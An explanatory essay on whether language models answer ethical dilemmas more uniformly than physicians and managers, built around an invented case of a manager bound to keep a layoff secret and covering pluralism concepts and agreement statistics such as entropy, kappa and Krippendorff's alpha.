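# Do Language Models Answer Ethical Dilemmas More Uniformly Than Human Professionals?

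## What is compared when models and professionals answer the same dilemma

Over the past few years, researchers have begun to give the same ethical dilemmas to language models and to physicians, managers and other practitioners, to see how much the answers vary within each group. They usually find that practitioners disagree with one another, while a model tends to repeat the same answer. How much this means depends a good deal on what the researchers compared, because studies with almost the same headline finding have compared quite different things.

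An invented case illustrates the differences. Ruth manages a team of nine at a software company. On Monday the head of personnel tells her in confidence that the company will cut Tom's job in six weeks, and she agrees to say nothing until the announcement. On Thursday Tom tells her that he and his wife have found a house and the mortgage papers are ready, and he asks whether she sees any reason not to sign. She can tell him to wait, which breaks the confidence however she phrases it, or she can say she can't advise him and let him take on thirty years of debt.

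### When a hard case is a dilemma

Christensen and Boneck (2010), in *Four Questions For Analyzing The Right-Versus-Right Dilemmas Of Managers*, teach accounting students with a nearly identical case, in which a senior manager knows that the company is about to lay off a friend who is planning to buy a home. They call it a right-versus-right problem and distinguish it from right-versus-wrong problems, such as what to do with a wallet found in the street or whether to obey a finance chief who wants to book $3.4 billion of operating expenses as assets. Refusing the finance chief may take a lot of courage, but nobody doubts that it is the right answer.

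Other questions are hard because the answer is difficult to find. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Olivier Sibony, who wrote *Noise* (2021) with Daniel Kahneman and Cass Sunstein, gave the example of a medical diagnosis. If two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong. But if two experienced managers gave Ruth opposite advice, that would not mean that either was wrong. A dilemma, then, is a case in which informed people can defend more than one answer and there is no agreed answer key.

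Philosophers usually use a stricter definition. *Moral Dilemmas*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a genuine dilemma as a situation in which a person is morally required to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Plato's example of returning a borrowed weapon to an owner who has since gone out of his mind fails the last condition, since preventing harm plainly outweighs returning property. Sartre's student, torn between joining the fight against the Germans and staying with a mother who has only him, is a better candidate. Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that a sound moral theory would leave no genuine dilemmas. According to the entry, not knowing which obligation prevails also does not show that neither does. Under the looser definition, Ruth's question may therefore have a right answer that nobody has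 demonstrated.

The evidence is mixed on whether Ruth's case meets even the looser definition. In *Whose Interests Come First, the Workers' or the Shareholders'?* (1997), the Los Angeles Times asked ethicists and public relations executives about a similar case, in which a bank's chief executive is in secret merger talks and an old schoolmate on his staff, who has just bought a house, asks whether his job is safe. They agreed that there was no single correct answer but that the chief executive must not lie, which rules out "your job is fine" as an answer for Ruth. However, in a BBC advice column excerpted by the Association for Psychological Science, the adviser told a manager in almost exactly Ruth's position that "there's a right answer here". One adviser's confidence doesn't settle the matter, but it suggests that researchers should check whether informed people disagree about a case before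 calling it a dilemma.

Studies vary a lot in how they check that their questions are real dilemmas. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, had a language model draft clinical cases and then had physicians review 110 of them. The physicians rejected 60, often because the medical evidence decided the question or because it was clear who had the authority to decide. In one of the remaining cases, parents want full treatment for a very premature baby with severe brain haemorrhages, several clinicians think the treatment disproportionate, and hospital policy and state law allow either course. Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues (2024), in *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, had three models write 1,248 multiple-choice questions on topics from the American College of Physicians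 Ethics Manual. The models were instructed to make the questions ambiguous, but the physicians who later answered a sample rated their complexity as only moderate. Some of those questions may well have an answer in the manual, and a physician who departs from that answer might simply be mistaken.

### Why the comparison is with professionals

Many researchers compare models with volunteers from an online panel, which is cheaper than recruiting professionals. But volunteers can disagree because they have overlooked part of the dilemma or aren't paying attention. One may advise Ruth to speak because it hasn't occurred to him that her promise counts for anything, and another may click the first option to finish sooner. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) recruited 461 people online for *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, 67 failed a simple attention check in the first session, and 68 of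 the 356 who came back failed one in the second. Professional training makes it less likely that people disagree because someone doesn't understand what is at stake, though it doesn't make them attentive.

Professionals also answer under codes of conduct, which narrow the range of their answers. McDonald, in *An Outstanding Dilemma*, discusses how accountants in British Columbia answered a case in which an executive's assistant, Ruth, finds her sister-in-law, a single mother with developmental disabilities, on a confidential layoff list. One respondent concluded from the accountants' code that Ruth must disclose her conflict of interest to her boss and keep the list secret. Another wanted her to ask that the most vulnerable workers be laid off first, so that they could start looking for new jobs before the others. McDonald accepted the duty of secrecy, thought the second proposal could be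 discriminatory, and suggested that Ruth press the company on severance and retraining instead. So the code ruled out privately warning the sister-in-law but left a fair amount open. Disagreement among people who share a code is better evidence of a real dilemma than disagreement among people who share no code. Ruth probably has an employment contract and a staff handbook rather than a professional code, and managers' answers may vary more than accountants' for that reason alone.

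In practice, professionals are also responsible for the outcomes of their decisions. Chandak and colleagues argue that society lets clinicians make value judgements because medical ethics binds them, and that an algorithm offers no comparable ground for trust. This is a good reason to treat physicians as the benchmark, but a survey reproduces the conditions behind it only in part. Their 25 physicians, recruited mainly through academic medical centres in the United States, worked through fifty written cases in about an hour, unpaid, with no patient waiting on the answer. Such a panel brings its training and ethical code to the comparison, but its members don't face the consequences of their answers.

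### How a model is put through a case

To test a model on Ruth's case, a researcher writes a text, called a prompt, that normally assigns a role, sets out the case and lists the options. Chandak and colleagues opened theirs with "You are an experienced physician providing medical advice to your patient", told the model to recommend one of two choices even if both were problematic, and then gave the case and the choices. The model replied in ordinary prose of any length. A second, smaller model classified each reply by the choice it recommended, and its classifications matched a human reader's on all fifty replies in a sample.

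This kind of instruction makes the question a forced choice, in which the respondent must pick one of the options given. For Ruth the options might be "tell Tom to wait" and "decline to advise him". The format makes answers easy to count and compare. But a sensible manager might first go back to the head of personnel and ask for permission to tell Tom early, and the format excludes that response. McDonald's advice to the accountants was similar. Chandak and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by writing cases with no obvious third option and with circumstances that made delay difficult. They acknowledge that their design leaves out consultation and negotiation, which can remove a clinical dilemma in practice.

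The researcher then sends the same prompt several more times, which is called repeated sampling. The answers can differ because a model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Chandak and colleagues put fifty cases to twelve models ten times each at a temperature of 1.0. Only nine of the 6,000 replies were refusals to choose.

### Four sources of spread

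Suppose that a hundred answers to Ruth's case come back and forty of them say that she should warn Tom. The total does not reveal where the split came from. At least four things could have produced it:

- The same respondent answered more than once and changed the answer. When the respondent is a model, this is within-model spread.
- Different people answered, as in a professional panel, where each practitioner judges the same cases independently.
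- Different models answered, and their usual answers differ. This is between-model spread.
- The wording varied. Perhaps some versions mentioned Tom's children, or put the option of warning him first.

People sometimes change their answers when they see the same dilemma again. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 lay participants, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answers about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the considerations were evenly balanced. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had 288 people rate the same life-and-death dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, on a seven-point scale. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other.

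These were volunteers, so the figures can't be assumed to apply to physicians. But they do show that a single round of answers can hide how inconsistent each person is. If Ruth's colleagues all leaned towards silence, but each gave the opposite answer one time in five, a panel of twenty-five would split 20 to 5 on average. Five colleagues who firmly disagreed with the other twenty would produce the same split. Only asking again could distinguish these cases, and in both physician studies each physician answered each question once.

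Studies usually do the opposite with models, asking each one the same question repeatedly. Chandak and colleagues asked each model ten times and each physician once, so they compared one model's consistency with the differences between 25 physicians. A closer human counterpart to the ten repeats would be a single physician who answered the case ten times and forgot it in between. Soffer and colleagues had three models answer each question once at default settings, and twelve physicians answer 125 questions each. This compares a group of models with a group of physicians, but does not measure whether any one model would repeat its answers.

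Both comparisons are worth making, but they measure different things. Within-model spread is relevant to whether Ruth would get the same advice if she asked her chatbot again tomorrow, and between-model spread to whether a manager down the corridor who uses another company's chatbot would get the same advice as Ruth.

Repeating a dilemma tests a person somewhat differently from a model. Researchers who retest people try to keep them from recognising the case. Keswani and colleagues reshuffled the order of the patients and of their features each time, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports a similar design with ten sessions over two weeks, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names. Some of the changes they recorded in people's answers could therefore be a response to presentation. People can also think between sessions, and a considered change of mind is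 not a fault. A model that receives the same prompt afresh has had no chance to reconsider, so any change in its answer comes from randomness in how it generates text.

A related problem is that Chandak and colleagues shuffled the two options separately for each physician but fixed the order for the models once, when they built each case. If being listed first makes an option more likely to be chosen, the varying order would add to disagreement among physicians, while the fixed order would make a model's ten answers look more consistent. The main comparison doesn't show how large this effect is, but it can only exaggerate the models' consistency relative to the physicians'.

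A single model given many roles, so that it answers as a panel, may still vary less than a group of people. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) tested a similar approach on economic tasks in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*. They created forty agents from each of three models, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude, and gave every agent the age, gender and academic background of a real person. As sellers in an auction, the agents set the lowest price they would accept, from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the prices was about 23 for the human subjects and roughly 8 to 12 for the three models. The task was not an ethical dilemma and the models are now old, but the result is a reason not to count forty roles as forty respondents.

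### Noise and value pluralism

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the word noise for unwanted variation in judgements that should be the same. They divide it into three kinds, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* summarises. Level noise is a difference in people's averages. Across many cases like Tom's, for example, some managers lean towards disclosure and others towards secrecy. Pattern noise is a difference in how people react to a particular case, as when a manager who nearly always keeps confidences makes an exception for mortgages because she once lost a house. Occasion noise is variation within one person, so that Ruth would have warned Tom on Thursday morning but not after a bad meeting that afternoon. Variation counts as noise only if it is unwanted, and Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, that he was thinking chiefly of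 an organisation that makes judgements and wants to speak with one voice. Ruth's employer may want that, if Tom's chance of a warning would otherwise depend on which manager he has.

Value pluralism is the view that several values can be equally basic and can conflict, so different answers may be equally defensible. On this view, Ruth's promise to the company and her concern for Tom are both real claims on her, and neither reduces to the other or always outranks it. Two managers may both understand the case fully, even if one warns Tom and the other keeps silent. Their disagreement would then not be an error, although a pluralist could still object if Ruth's own answer depended on how her afternoon meeting had gone.

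## Three readings of uniform answers

Suppose Ruth's company gives all its managers the same chatbot, and the chatbot advises silence whenever a manager describes a case like Tom's. This could be good, because Tom's chance of a warning no longer depends on which manager he has. It could also be a worry, because the managers still disagree and nobody can see it any more. Or the answers may be less uniform than they seem, since another company's chatbot might have advised Ruth to speak. These readings are compatible to a degree, and Soffer and colleagues put forward the first two in consecutive paragraphs.

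### Uniformity as an improvement

The main argument for uniform answers is that like cases should be treated alike. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from a book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, cites a study of asylum cases randomly assigned to American judges. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. Because the cases were assigned randomly, differences between applicants are unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the outcome depended a good deal on which judge an applicant got. Sunstein told UChicago News that in a fair system, people shouldn't benefit or suffer from luck in who decides their case.

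Tom could make this complaint even if both answers to his question are defensible. He might accept that the company never warns anyone before an announcement. He would find it harder to accept that a colleague with a more talkative manager heard in time to cancel her mortgage.

Sunstein also argues that noise is expensive. In *Algorithms Eliminate Noise*, a talk for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, he described an insurance company whose underwriters set very different premiums for the same business. The executives had predicted a small fraction of the variation that Kahneman found. A firm pays for each such error separately, so the errors don't cancel out as people tend to assume. Sunstein said that algorithms eliminate noise by definition. He cited a study of bail decisions in which replacing the human decision with an algorithm could cut crime by up to 25% without changing the jailing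 rate. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) extends the argument to public agencies but cautions that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination if their data reflect it.

The bail example doesn't apply very well to dilemmas. Researchers can check the bail algorithm against crime rates, but nothing comparable would show whether Ruth should have warned Tom. A review of *Noise* in Prospect points out that the book exempts evaluative judgements from its argument about error because they may have no true value. The reviewer still thinks it right to call uneven sentencing unfair. So the argument from fairness seems to apply to dilemmas, but the argument from accuracy depends on there being a right answer, which dilemmas may not have.

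A steady adviser is also easier for other people to inspect. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare judgement to target shooting. If a team's shots all land in the same place off the bull's-eye, an observer can predict the next shot and look for a cause, such as a bent gunsight. If the shots scatter, the observer has no particular fault to repair. Ruth's employer could put fifty layoff cases to the chatbot in an afternoon, discover that it always advises silence, and decide whether that advice is acceptable. The employer would struggle to learn as much about forty managers whose answers vary with the case, the person and the day.

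Soffer and colleagues suggest, more ambitiously, that models may have absorbed the context in which leading ethicists wrote, and could therefore act as consultants who interpret established frameworks consistently. They don't claim that the models are brilliant. Agreement among the models is evidence that their advice is consistent, but it doesn't show whether they understood the ethicists. Testing that would require comparing the models' answers with the ethicists' own conclusions.

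### Uniformity as hidden disagreement

The opposite view starts from training. Developers typically collect people's ratings of a model's answers and adjust the model towards answers that people prefer on average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) objects that this treats variation between people as noise when it may be useful information. If a third of experienced managers would warn Tom, Ruth might want to know that before she decides, and a chatbot that only advises silence doesn't tell her.

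Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model could do better. They call the first Overton pluralism, after a term in political science for the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question x, they write W(x) for the set of all reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), meaning that its reply includes every reasonable answer and no others.

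For Ruth, such a reply would set out the case for telling Tom to wait and the case for declining to advise him. It would probably add that she could ask the head of personnel for permission to tell him early. It would not suggest assuring Tom that his job is safe. Someone still has to decide which answers to include. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping their answers and requiring a minimum level of support, but they acknowledge that a badly drawn window produces false balance. If the minimum were low enough, lying to Tom would be among the answers included.

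Steerable pluralism requires a model to adopt a perspective on request. The user or developer supplies an attribute a, such as a value, a school of thought or a culture, and the reply M(x, a) has to follow from it. For example, Ruth's employer might supply its confidentiality policy. If the policy were strict, a model that applied it faithfully would advise silence every time. This uniformity would be acceptable, since a hard case may have only one faithful answer once the framework is fixed. If another employer's policy put employees' financial security first, the model should instead advise giving a warning.

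*Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies this idea to organisations and argues that the model should use the policy itself, not just copy the answers it tends to produce. In one of the domains it covers, models had similar accuracy in their final answers even though they differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the target. Two chatbots might both advise Ruth to keep quiet, one because of the policy and the other out of general caution. Nobody would notice the difference until the company added an exception for employees about to take on a large debt.

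Under distributional pluralism, the model should give each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. Suppose that out of a hundred managers, sixty would decline to advise Tom, thirty-five would tell him to wait, and five would tell him his job is safe. Over many conversations, the model should reproduce this 60–35–5 split, including the lie. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that restricting the model to reasonable answers could mitigate this problem. Without the lie, the model would decline to advise Tom about 63% of the time and tell him to wait about 37% of the time. They also ask which population a general-purpose chatbot should represent. Managers and people who have lost their jobs would presumably split differently on Tom's case.

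A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. If the chatbot sends every manager the same balanced memo, it is Overton-pluralistic, but its answers don't vary. If it gives one-line answers, advising silence in 63 conversations and a warning in 37, it matches the managers' distribution but shows each of them only one side. A model that follows any policy it receives might still give everyone the same answer when it receives none. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions, and that Overton and distributional pluralism in particular may conflict.

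Chandak and colleagues found a mixture of this kind in medicine. The models' written replies usually mentioned values on both sides of a case, but the recommendation stayed the same from run to run, even where physicians split. They call this Overton pluralism without distributional pluralism, and leave steerability as an open question. Their test for Overton pluralism is weaker than the original definition. It checks whether a reply discusses the values that favour each option before committing to one, whereas Sorensen and colleagues contrast an Overton-pluralistic reply with one that picks a single answer. A chatbot that told Ruth "I understand your concern for Tom, but you must keep your promise" could do well on the weaker test.

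It is also doubtful that an adviser should be distributionally pluralistic. The property is useful when a researcher wants a model to stand in for a population, for example to pilot a survey. But Ruth wants help with a decision, and a model that chose its advice at random, in proportion to how professionals split, would bring back the lottery that Sunstein complains about. Sorensen and colleagues themselves say that this randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. So failing to split as professionals do is a weak criticism of a model as an adviser, though it is a stronger one when the model presents one side as if all informed people took it.

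Researchers disagree about whether training really removes the diversity. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after the training stage that makes them follow instructions and suit people's preferences. On questions from international opinion surveys, the distance between the answers of Gemma, a Google model, and those of Americans rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 would mean identical distributions. The distance also rose in most of the other comparisons. But Lake et al. (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, attribute most of the apparent loss of diversity to the removal of poor answers and to longer replies that combine what several shorter ones used to contain. A forced choice about Tom would miss any diversity within a reply, because it counts only the final recommendation.

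Other researchers have tried to add the missing diversity. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to offer several perspectives, replacing an earlier system that summarised the responses of several community-specific models. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that varying the output isn't enough, because none of the three definitions adequately covers how people organise and contest their values. Among Ruth, Tom and the head of personnel, for example, one controls the information and another will lose his job, so they are not three equal samples of opinion.

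The strongest concern about hidden disagreement is scale. A patient who dislikes a physician's advice can ask another physician, and members of a care team can argue with each other. Chandak and colleagues point out that patient-facing models lack comparable safeguards, and they warn of a "deployment monoculture" in which one model's priorities reach everyone who consults it. If every manager in an industry used Ruth's chatbot, nobody in Tom's position would get a warning. Without it, some would be warned, but only by luck, and someone who cares mainly about equal treatment may not mind losing those warnings.

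### Uniformity as a product of the count

Both of these views assume that the answers are uniform. Whether they are depends on what the researchers counted, because ten matching replies from one model don't show that different models agree.

INSEAD Knowledge's *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions* reports that eight models gave noticeably different advice about a colleague who showed signs of impairment at work. In an aviation case, one model switched from recommending informal handling to recommending immediate escalation when the researchers turned on its thinking mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Chandak and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in how diverse value priorities were among their models and among their physicians. These results suggest that a second chatbot often won't confirm what the first one said, though a manager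 who reads that "AI is consistent" might reasonably expect it to.

Sunstein's phrase "by definition" fits a fixed rule, which always returns the same output for the same input. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its consistency has to be measured. Training is also partly random. According to *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, in the Michigan Law Review, developers who train a model twice from scratch on the same data can end up with two different models. So even if a chatbot always gives Ruth the same advice, another training run might have produced one that consistently gives different advice. If her company changes supplier next year, the advice every manager gets on Tom's case could change on the same day.

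This limits the claims on both sides. Uniform treatment and a deployment monoculture both require everyone to use the same model with the same settings. If managers choose their own chatbots, Tom's chances depend on which one Ruth uses instead of on her temperament, and some of the old variety in decisions survives by accident. Similarly, an audit covers only the version and configuration that the auditor tested. These limits matter little to a company that has installed one chatbot and fixed its settings, because it only needs that model's answers to be consistent.

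Some evidence also counts against this view. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a paper on using models in law, reports that people disagreed far more than models did, and that the models' results converged across model families, settings and prompts. The three models in Soffer and colleagues' study also agreed with one another fairly often. Variation between models therefore can't explain away the whole finding, though legal questions are not necessarily dilemmas in the sense used here.

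### Where the readings part

Four questions separate these views, and each view implies different answers.

1. *Are models in fact more uniform than professionals?* Anyone who welcomes uniformity, or fears it, has to expect low spread at the level where people use the models, which for a profession whose members use many chatbots means low between-model spread. Someone who puts the uniformity down to the count expects only low within-model spread, with different models spreading out roughly as a professional panel does.

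2. *Does the uniformity survive rewording?* The fairness argument requires that it does. If Ruth gets one answer when she writes "Tom is about to sign" and another when she writes "Tom is buying a house", her phrasing has merely replaced her mood as the source of luck. The worry about a monoculture also presupposes priorities that hold steady across wordings. If repetition of an identical prompt produces the uniformity, it should weaken once researchers vary the text. The evidence so far points both ways. Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary of the study by Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, says that models often reacted more sharply than people to small changes in a scenario. In Chandak and colleagues' clinical cases, on the other hand, paraphrasing changed few recommendations.

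3. *Is professional disagreement noise or a difference in values?* If it is mostly noise in the everyday sense, professionals should often reverse themselves when they see a case again, or drop their answer once a colleague points out what they missed. If it comes from values, they should repeat their answers and defend them by appeal to different obligations. Soffer and colleagues mention questions about adolescents seeking sexual health advice, where the models all upheld confidentiality and some physicians argued for exceptions because of the risks. Those physicians may have been lax about a principle, or they may have weighed it against another. Retesting would not settle the matter for an employer that wants one answer from everybody. The Michigan Law Review piece objects that defining noise as unwanted skips the question of who decides what is wanted, and asks why it should be the lenient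 judges, and not the average ones, who count as noisy.

4. *Is agreement a sign of good judgement?* Soffer and colleagues' hope for models as consultants implies that the answer on which models agree should tend to match what experienced ethicists conclude after deliberation. On the pluralist view, models might agree just as firmly where the ethicists remain divided, and their agreement would then be misleading. If the uniformity comes from the count, ten replies from one model are worth little more than one reply as evidence, and even agreement between models is informative only so far as their developers built them independently. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's own image supports some caution. From the back of the target, an observer can see that the shots lie close together but has no idea where the bull's-eye is, and for Tom's case there may not be one.

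## How answer spread is measured

Suppose researchers put Tom's case to three groups of respondents and count how many in each advise Ruth to stay silent and how many to warn him. The counts in this table are invented.

| Who answered | Silence | Warn Tom | Pairwise agreement | Decision entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty managers, once each | 11 | 9 | 47.9% | 0.99 bits |
| One model, asked twenty times | 20 | 0 | 100% | 0 bits |
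| Five models, the usual answer of each | 4 | 1 | 60% | 0.72 bits |

Even with the same case and the same measure, the result depends on whether the managers are compared with the single model or with the five models. The single model was about twice as consistent as the managers. The five models agreed with each other only modestly more often than the managers did, and one more model advising a warning would have reversed that difference by lowering the models' agreement to 40% of pairs.

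### Pairwise agreement and entropy

Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of respondents who give the same answer. If n people answer a case, and n₁ of them choose one option and n₂ the other, then

P = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

with one more term on top for each further option. Twenty managers make 190 pairs. The eleven who advise silence form 55 matching pairs and the nine who advise a warning form 36, so P is 91/190, or 47.9%. The measure suits any question with fixed options, and it is easy to interpret. If Tom's case went to one manager at random and a colleague's identical case went to another, this is the chance that both would get the same advice.

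A figure of 47.9% means the group is almost evenly split. The lowest value that twenty people can produce on a two-option question is 47.4%, which comes from a 10–10 split.

Decision entropy measures the same spread in bits. If p is the share of answers that go to an option, then

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the options. With two options it is 0 when all answers match and 1 when they split evenly. It suits comparisons across many cases, but it rises steeply as soon as anybody dissents, so middling values are easy to misread. One dissenter among twenty already gives 0.29 bits. The median of 0.855 bits that Chandak and colleagues report for their 25 physicians sounds like almost complete division, but it is what an 18–7 split gives.

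Group size affects the two measures differently. A 4–1 split among five models and a 16–4 split among twenty managers both have an entropy of 0.72 bits, but pairwise agreement is 60% for the models and 66.3% for the managers. Agreement differs because its formula never pairs respondents with themselves, which matters more in a small group. On average, a sample's pairwise agreement matches the population's at any sample size, while its entropy is too low when the sample is small. Two managers drawn from an evenly divided profession would show 0 bits half of the time and 1 bit the other half, averaging 0.5 when the true value is 1. With the same even division, samples of ten average about 0.92 bits and samples of 25 about 0.97, so this error shrinks quickly and can't explain a gap as large as the one between Chandak and colleagues' models and physicians.

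A bigger problem is that cases everyone agrees on can hide disagreement on the rest. Suppose that a study has fifty cases, and that the managers all agree on forty of them and split 11–9 on the other ten. Their average pairwise agreement is 89.6%, so a model that gives the same answer every time it sees a case scores only about ten points higher. On the ten split cases, the gap is 52 points. *Beyond correlation* (2024) makes a similar point about studies that compare human and machine labels. Because one overall score can hide important discrepancies, the paper examines results separately according to how uncertain the human labels are.

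### Agreement by chance

Raw agreement can also be high simply because one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two managers review the same hundred cases like Tom's, and each advises silence in ninety and a warning in ten, picking the ten independently. They will both advise silence in about 81 cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both advise a warning in about one (0.1 × 0.1). They therefore agree on about 82% of cases, even though knowing one manager's answer to a case doesn't help predict the other's.

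Kappa corrects for this. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

For the two managers, Pₒ and Pₑ are both 0.82, so kappa is 0. Cohen's kappa suits two raters. To get Pₑ, it multiplies each rater's own rate of choosing an option by the other's, then adds up the results for all the options. Fleiss' kappa suits larger groups. It averages pairwise agreement over all the cases to get Pₒ. To get Pₑ, it pools everyone's answers, squares each option's share and adds up the squares.

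Kappa requires several cases and some variation in the answers. On a single case, Fleiss' formula gives −1/(n − 1) if anyone disagrees, whatever the split, and is undefined (0/0) if everyone agrees. The table above therefore has no kappa column. Kappa would also be undefined for a model that advised silence in every case, no matter how many times it was asked.

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, report both raw agreement and agreement corrected for chance. They put 60 short medical ethics cases to five models, three times each, and took each model's majority answer. On the 59 cases that all five answered, pairs of models agreed 79.0% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.55. Roughly 37% of the majority answers were "yes", so chance alone would produce about 53% agreement (0.37² + 0.63²). The kappa value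 means that the models' agreement was a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Correcting for chance can change which group of answers looks more uniform. In the same study, the models agreed more often on the eight hard cases (80.0%) than on the seventeen easy ones (75.3%), but kappa was slightly lower on the hard cases (0.47 against 0.49). These figures imply that the models gave the more common answer about three quarters of the time on hard cases and closer to 60% of the time on easy ones, so more agreement would be expected by chance on the hard cases. With only eight hard cases, neither difference means much.

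Kappa may not always be the better figure. If every manager in the company nearly always advises silence, Tom will probably get the same treatment whoever his manager is, and raw agreement correctly reflects that. Kappa treats agreement from that shared habit as chance. It is more useful for finding out whether two respondents single out the same cases for different treatment, which is closer to asking whether they share a way of judging.

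### The number of options

When respondents use k options equally often, chance agreement is 1/k, or 50% with two options, 33% with three and 25% with four. An observed agreement of 60% therefore gives a kappa of 0.20 on a two-option question and 0.47 on a four-option question.

Two results from 2026 show that groups with similar percentage agreement can have very different kappas. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), three management academics classified 15 business tasks before the main study began. They agreed in 82.2% of pairs, barely more than Mitsuyama and colleagues' models did, but their Fleiss' kappa was far higher, at 0.731. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 34%, presumably because the academics sorted the tasks into three levels (strategic, tactical and operational) and used all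 three about equally.

Adding an option also changes the raw figures. Suppose the managers may now advise Ruth to ask the head of personnel for permission to tell Tom, and that, in another set of invented counts, twelve choose this, five choose silence and three choose a warning. The most popular answer now has twelve supporters instead of eleven, but pairwise agreement has fallen from 47.9% to 41.6%. Entropy has risen to 1.35 bits, partly because its maximum for k options is log₂ k, which is 1 bit for two options and 1.58 for three. Comparing entropies across questions with different numbers of options therefore requires dividing each by its maximum first.

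### Krippendorff's alpha

Professionals are busy, and in many studies each of them answers only some of the cases. Others ask for a rating instead of a choice. Krippendorff's alpha is designed for both situations. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, define it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the average disagreement observed between pairs of raters and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the raters had assigned their labels at random. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, and a negative value means that the raters disagree systematically.

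Krippendorff's alpha lets the researcher choose how to measure disagreement. On a five-point scale, basic kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as being as serious a disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5, while alpha with squared differences counts the second pair as sixteen times worse. Alpha also needs only two ratings per case, which can come from any raters. Chandak and colleagues used it when eight physicians labelled how each option in a set of cases bore on four medical values, with two or three physicians per case. The labels were ordered from "violates" through "neutral" to "promotes". Pairs of physicians agreed on 59.0% of the labels, with an alpha of 0.527, and most disagreements were between "neutral" and another label, not between "violates" and "promotes".

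### Ratings and value profiles

For ratings and other numbers, the usual measure of spread is the standard deviation:

s = √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)]

where x̄ is the average answer. Suppose twenty managers say on a scale from 1 to 7 how strongly they would favour warning Tom. If ten answer 3 and ten answer 5, the standard deviation is about 1. If ten answer 1 and ten answer 7, it is about 3. The entropy is exactly 1 bit both times, because entropy depends only on how many people gave each answer and ignores how far apart the answers are.

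The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of models by uniformity. In the auction task that Feng and colleagues gave to models and people, GPT-4o's minimum prices had the largest standard deviation of the three models but the lowest entropy, at 1.4 bits against 2.9 and 3.0 for the two versions of Claude. GPT-4o seems to have used a few prices that were far apart, while the Claude models used many prices close together. People's prices varied more than any model's on both measures, with an entropy of 5.1 bits.

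The same study also shows that varied decisions do not necessarily lead to varied results. The standard deviation of profits per round was about 30 for people and 28 to 29 for the models. Profit in this kind of auction depends mainly on what the bidders are willing to pay, so differences between the sellers' decisions had little effect on it.

Sometimes researchers want to compare priorities across a whole set of cases. Chandak and colleagues estimated a profile for each model and physician, meaning four weights that add up to 1, one for each medical value. The distance between two profiles P and Q is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let M be the average of the two profiles. Then

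JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

where H is the entropy from before. The divergence is 0 when the profiles are identical, and with logarithms to base 2 it can't exceed 1. If one manager puts 70% of the weight on keeping confidences and 30% on protecting staff, and another does the reverse, their average is 50–50. Its entropy is 1 bit, each manager's own is 0.881, and the divergence is 0.119. With natural logarithms the same pair would score 0.082, so a reader has to know which base the researchers used.

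Chandak and colleagues measured a group's spread as the average divergence between all pairs of its members. It was 0.0998 for 12 models and 0.1135 for 25 physicians. The profiles being compared are estimates, and estimation errors tend to increase the divergence between them. Each physician's profile came from 50 single answers and each model's from 500, so the measure may make the physicians look somewhat more diverse than they are. It also can't show whether two respondents with the same profile would agree on a particular case, such as Tom's.

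Free-text replies are harder to compare than any of these, partly because researchers disagree about how much similarity to expect between two replies.

### One rater against an average

A comparison is unequal if researchers ask one model many times but ask many managers only once each. It is also unequal if they compare a model with the average of a panel but compare the panel's members only with each other.

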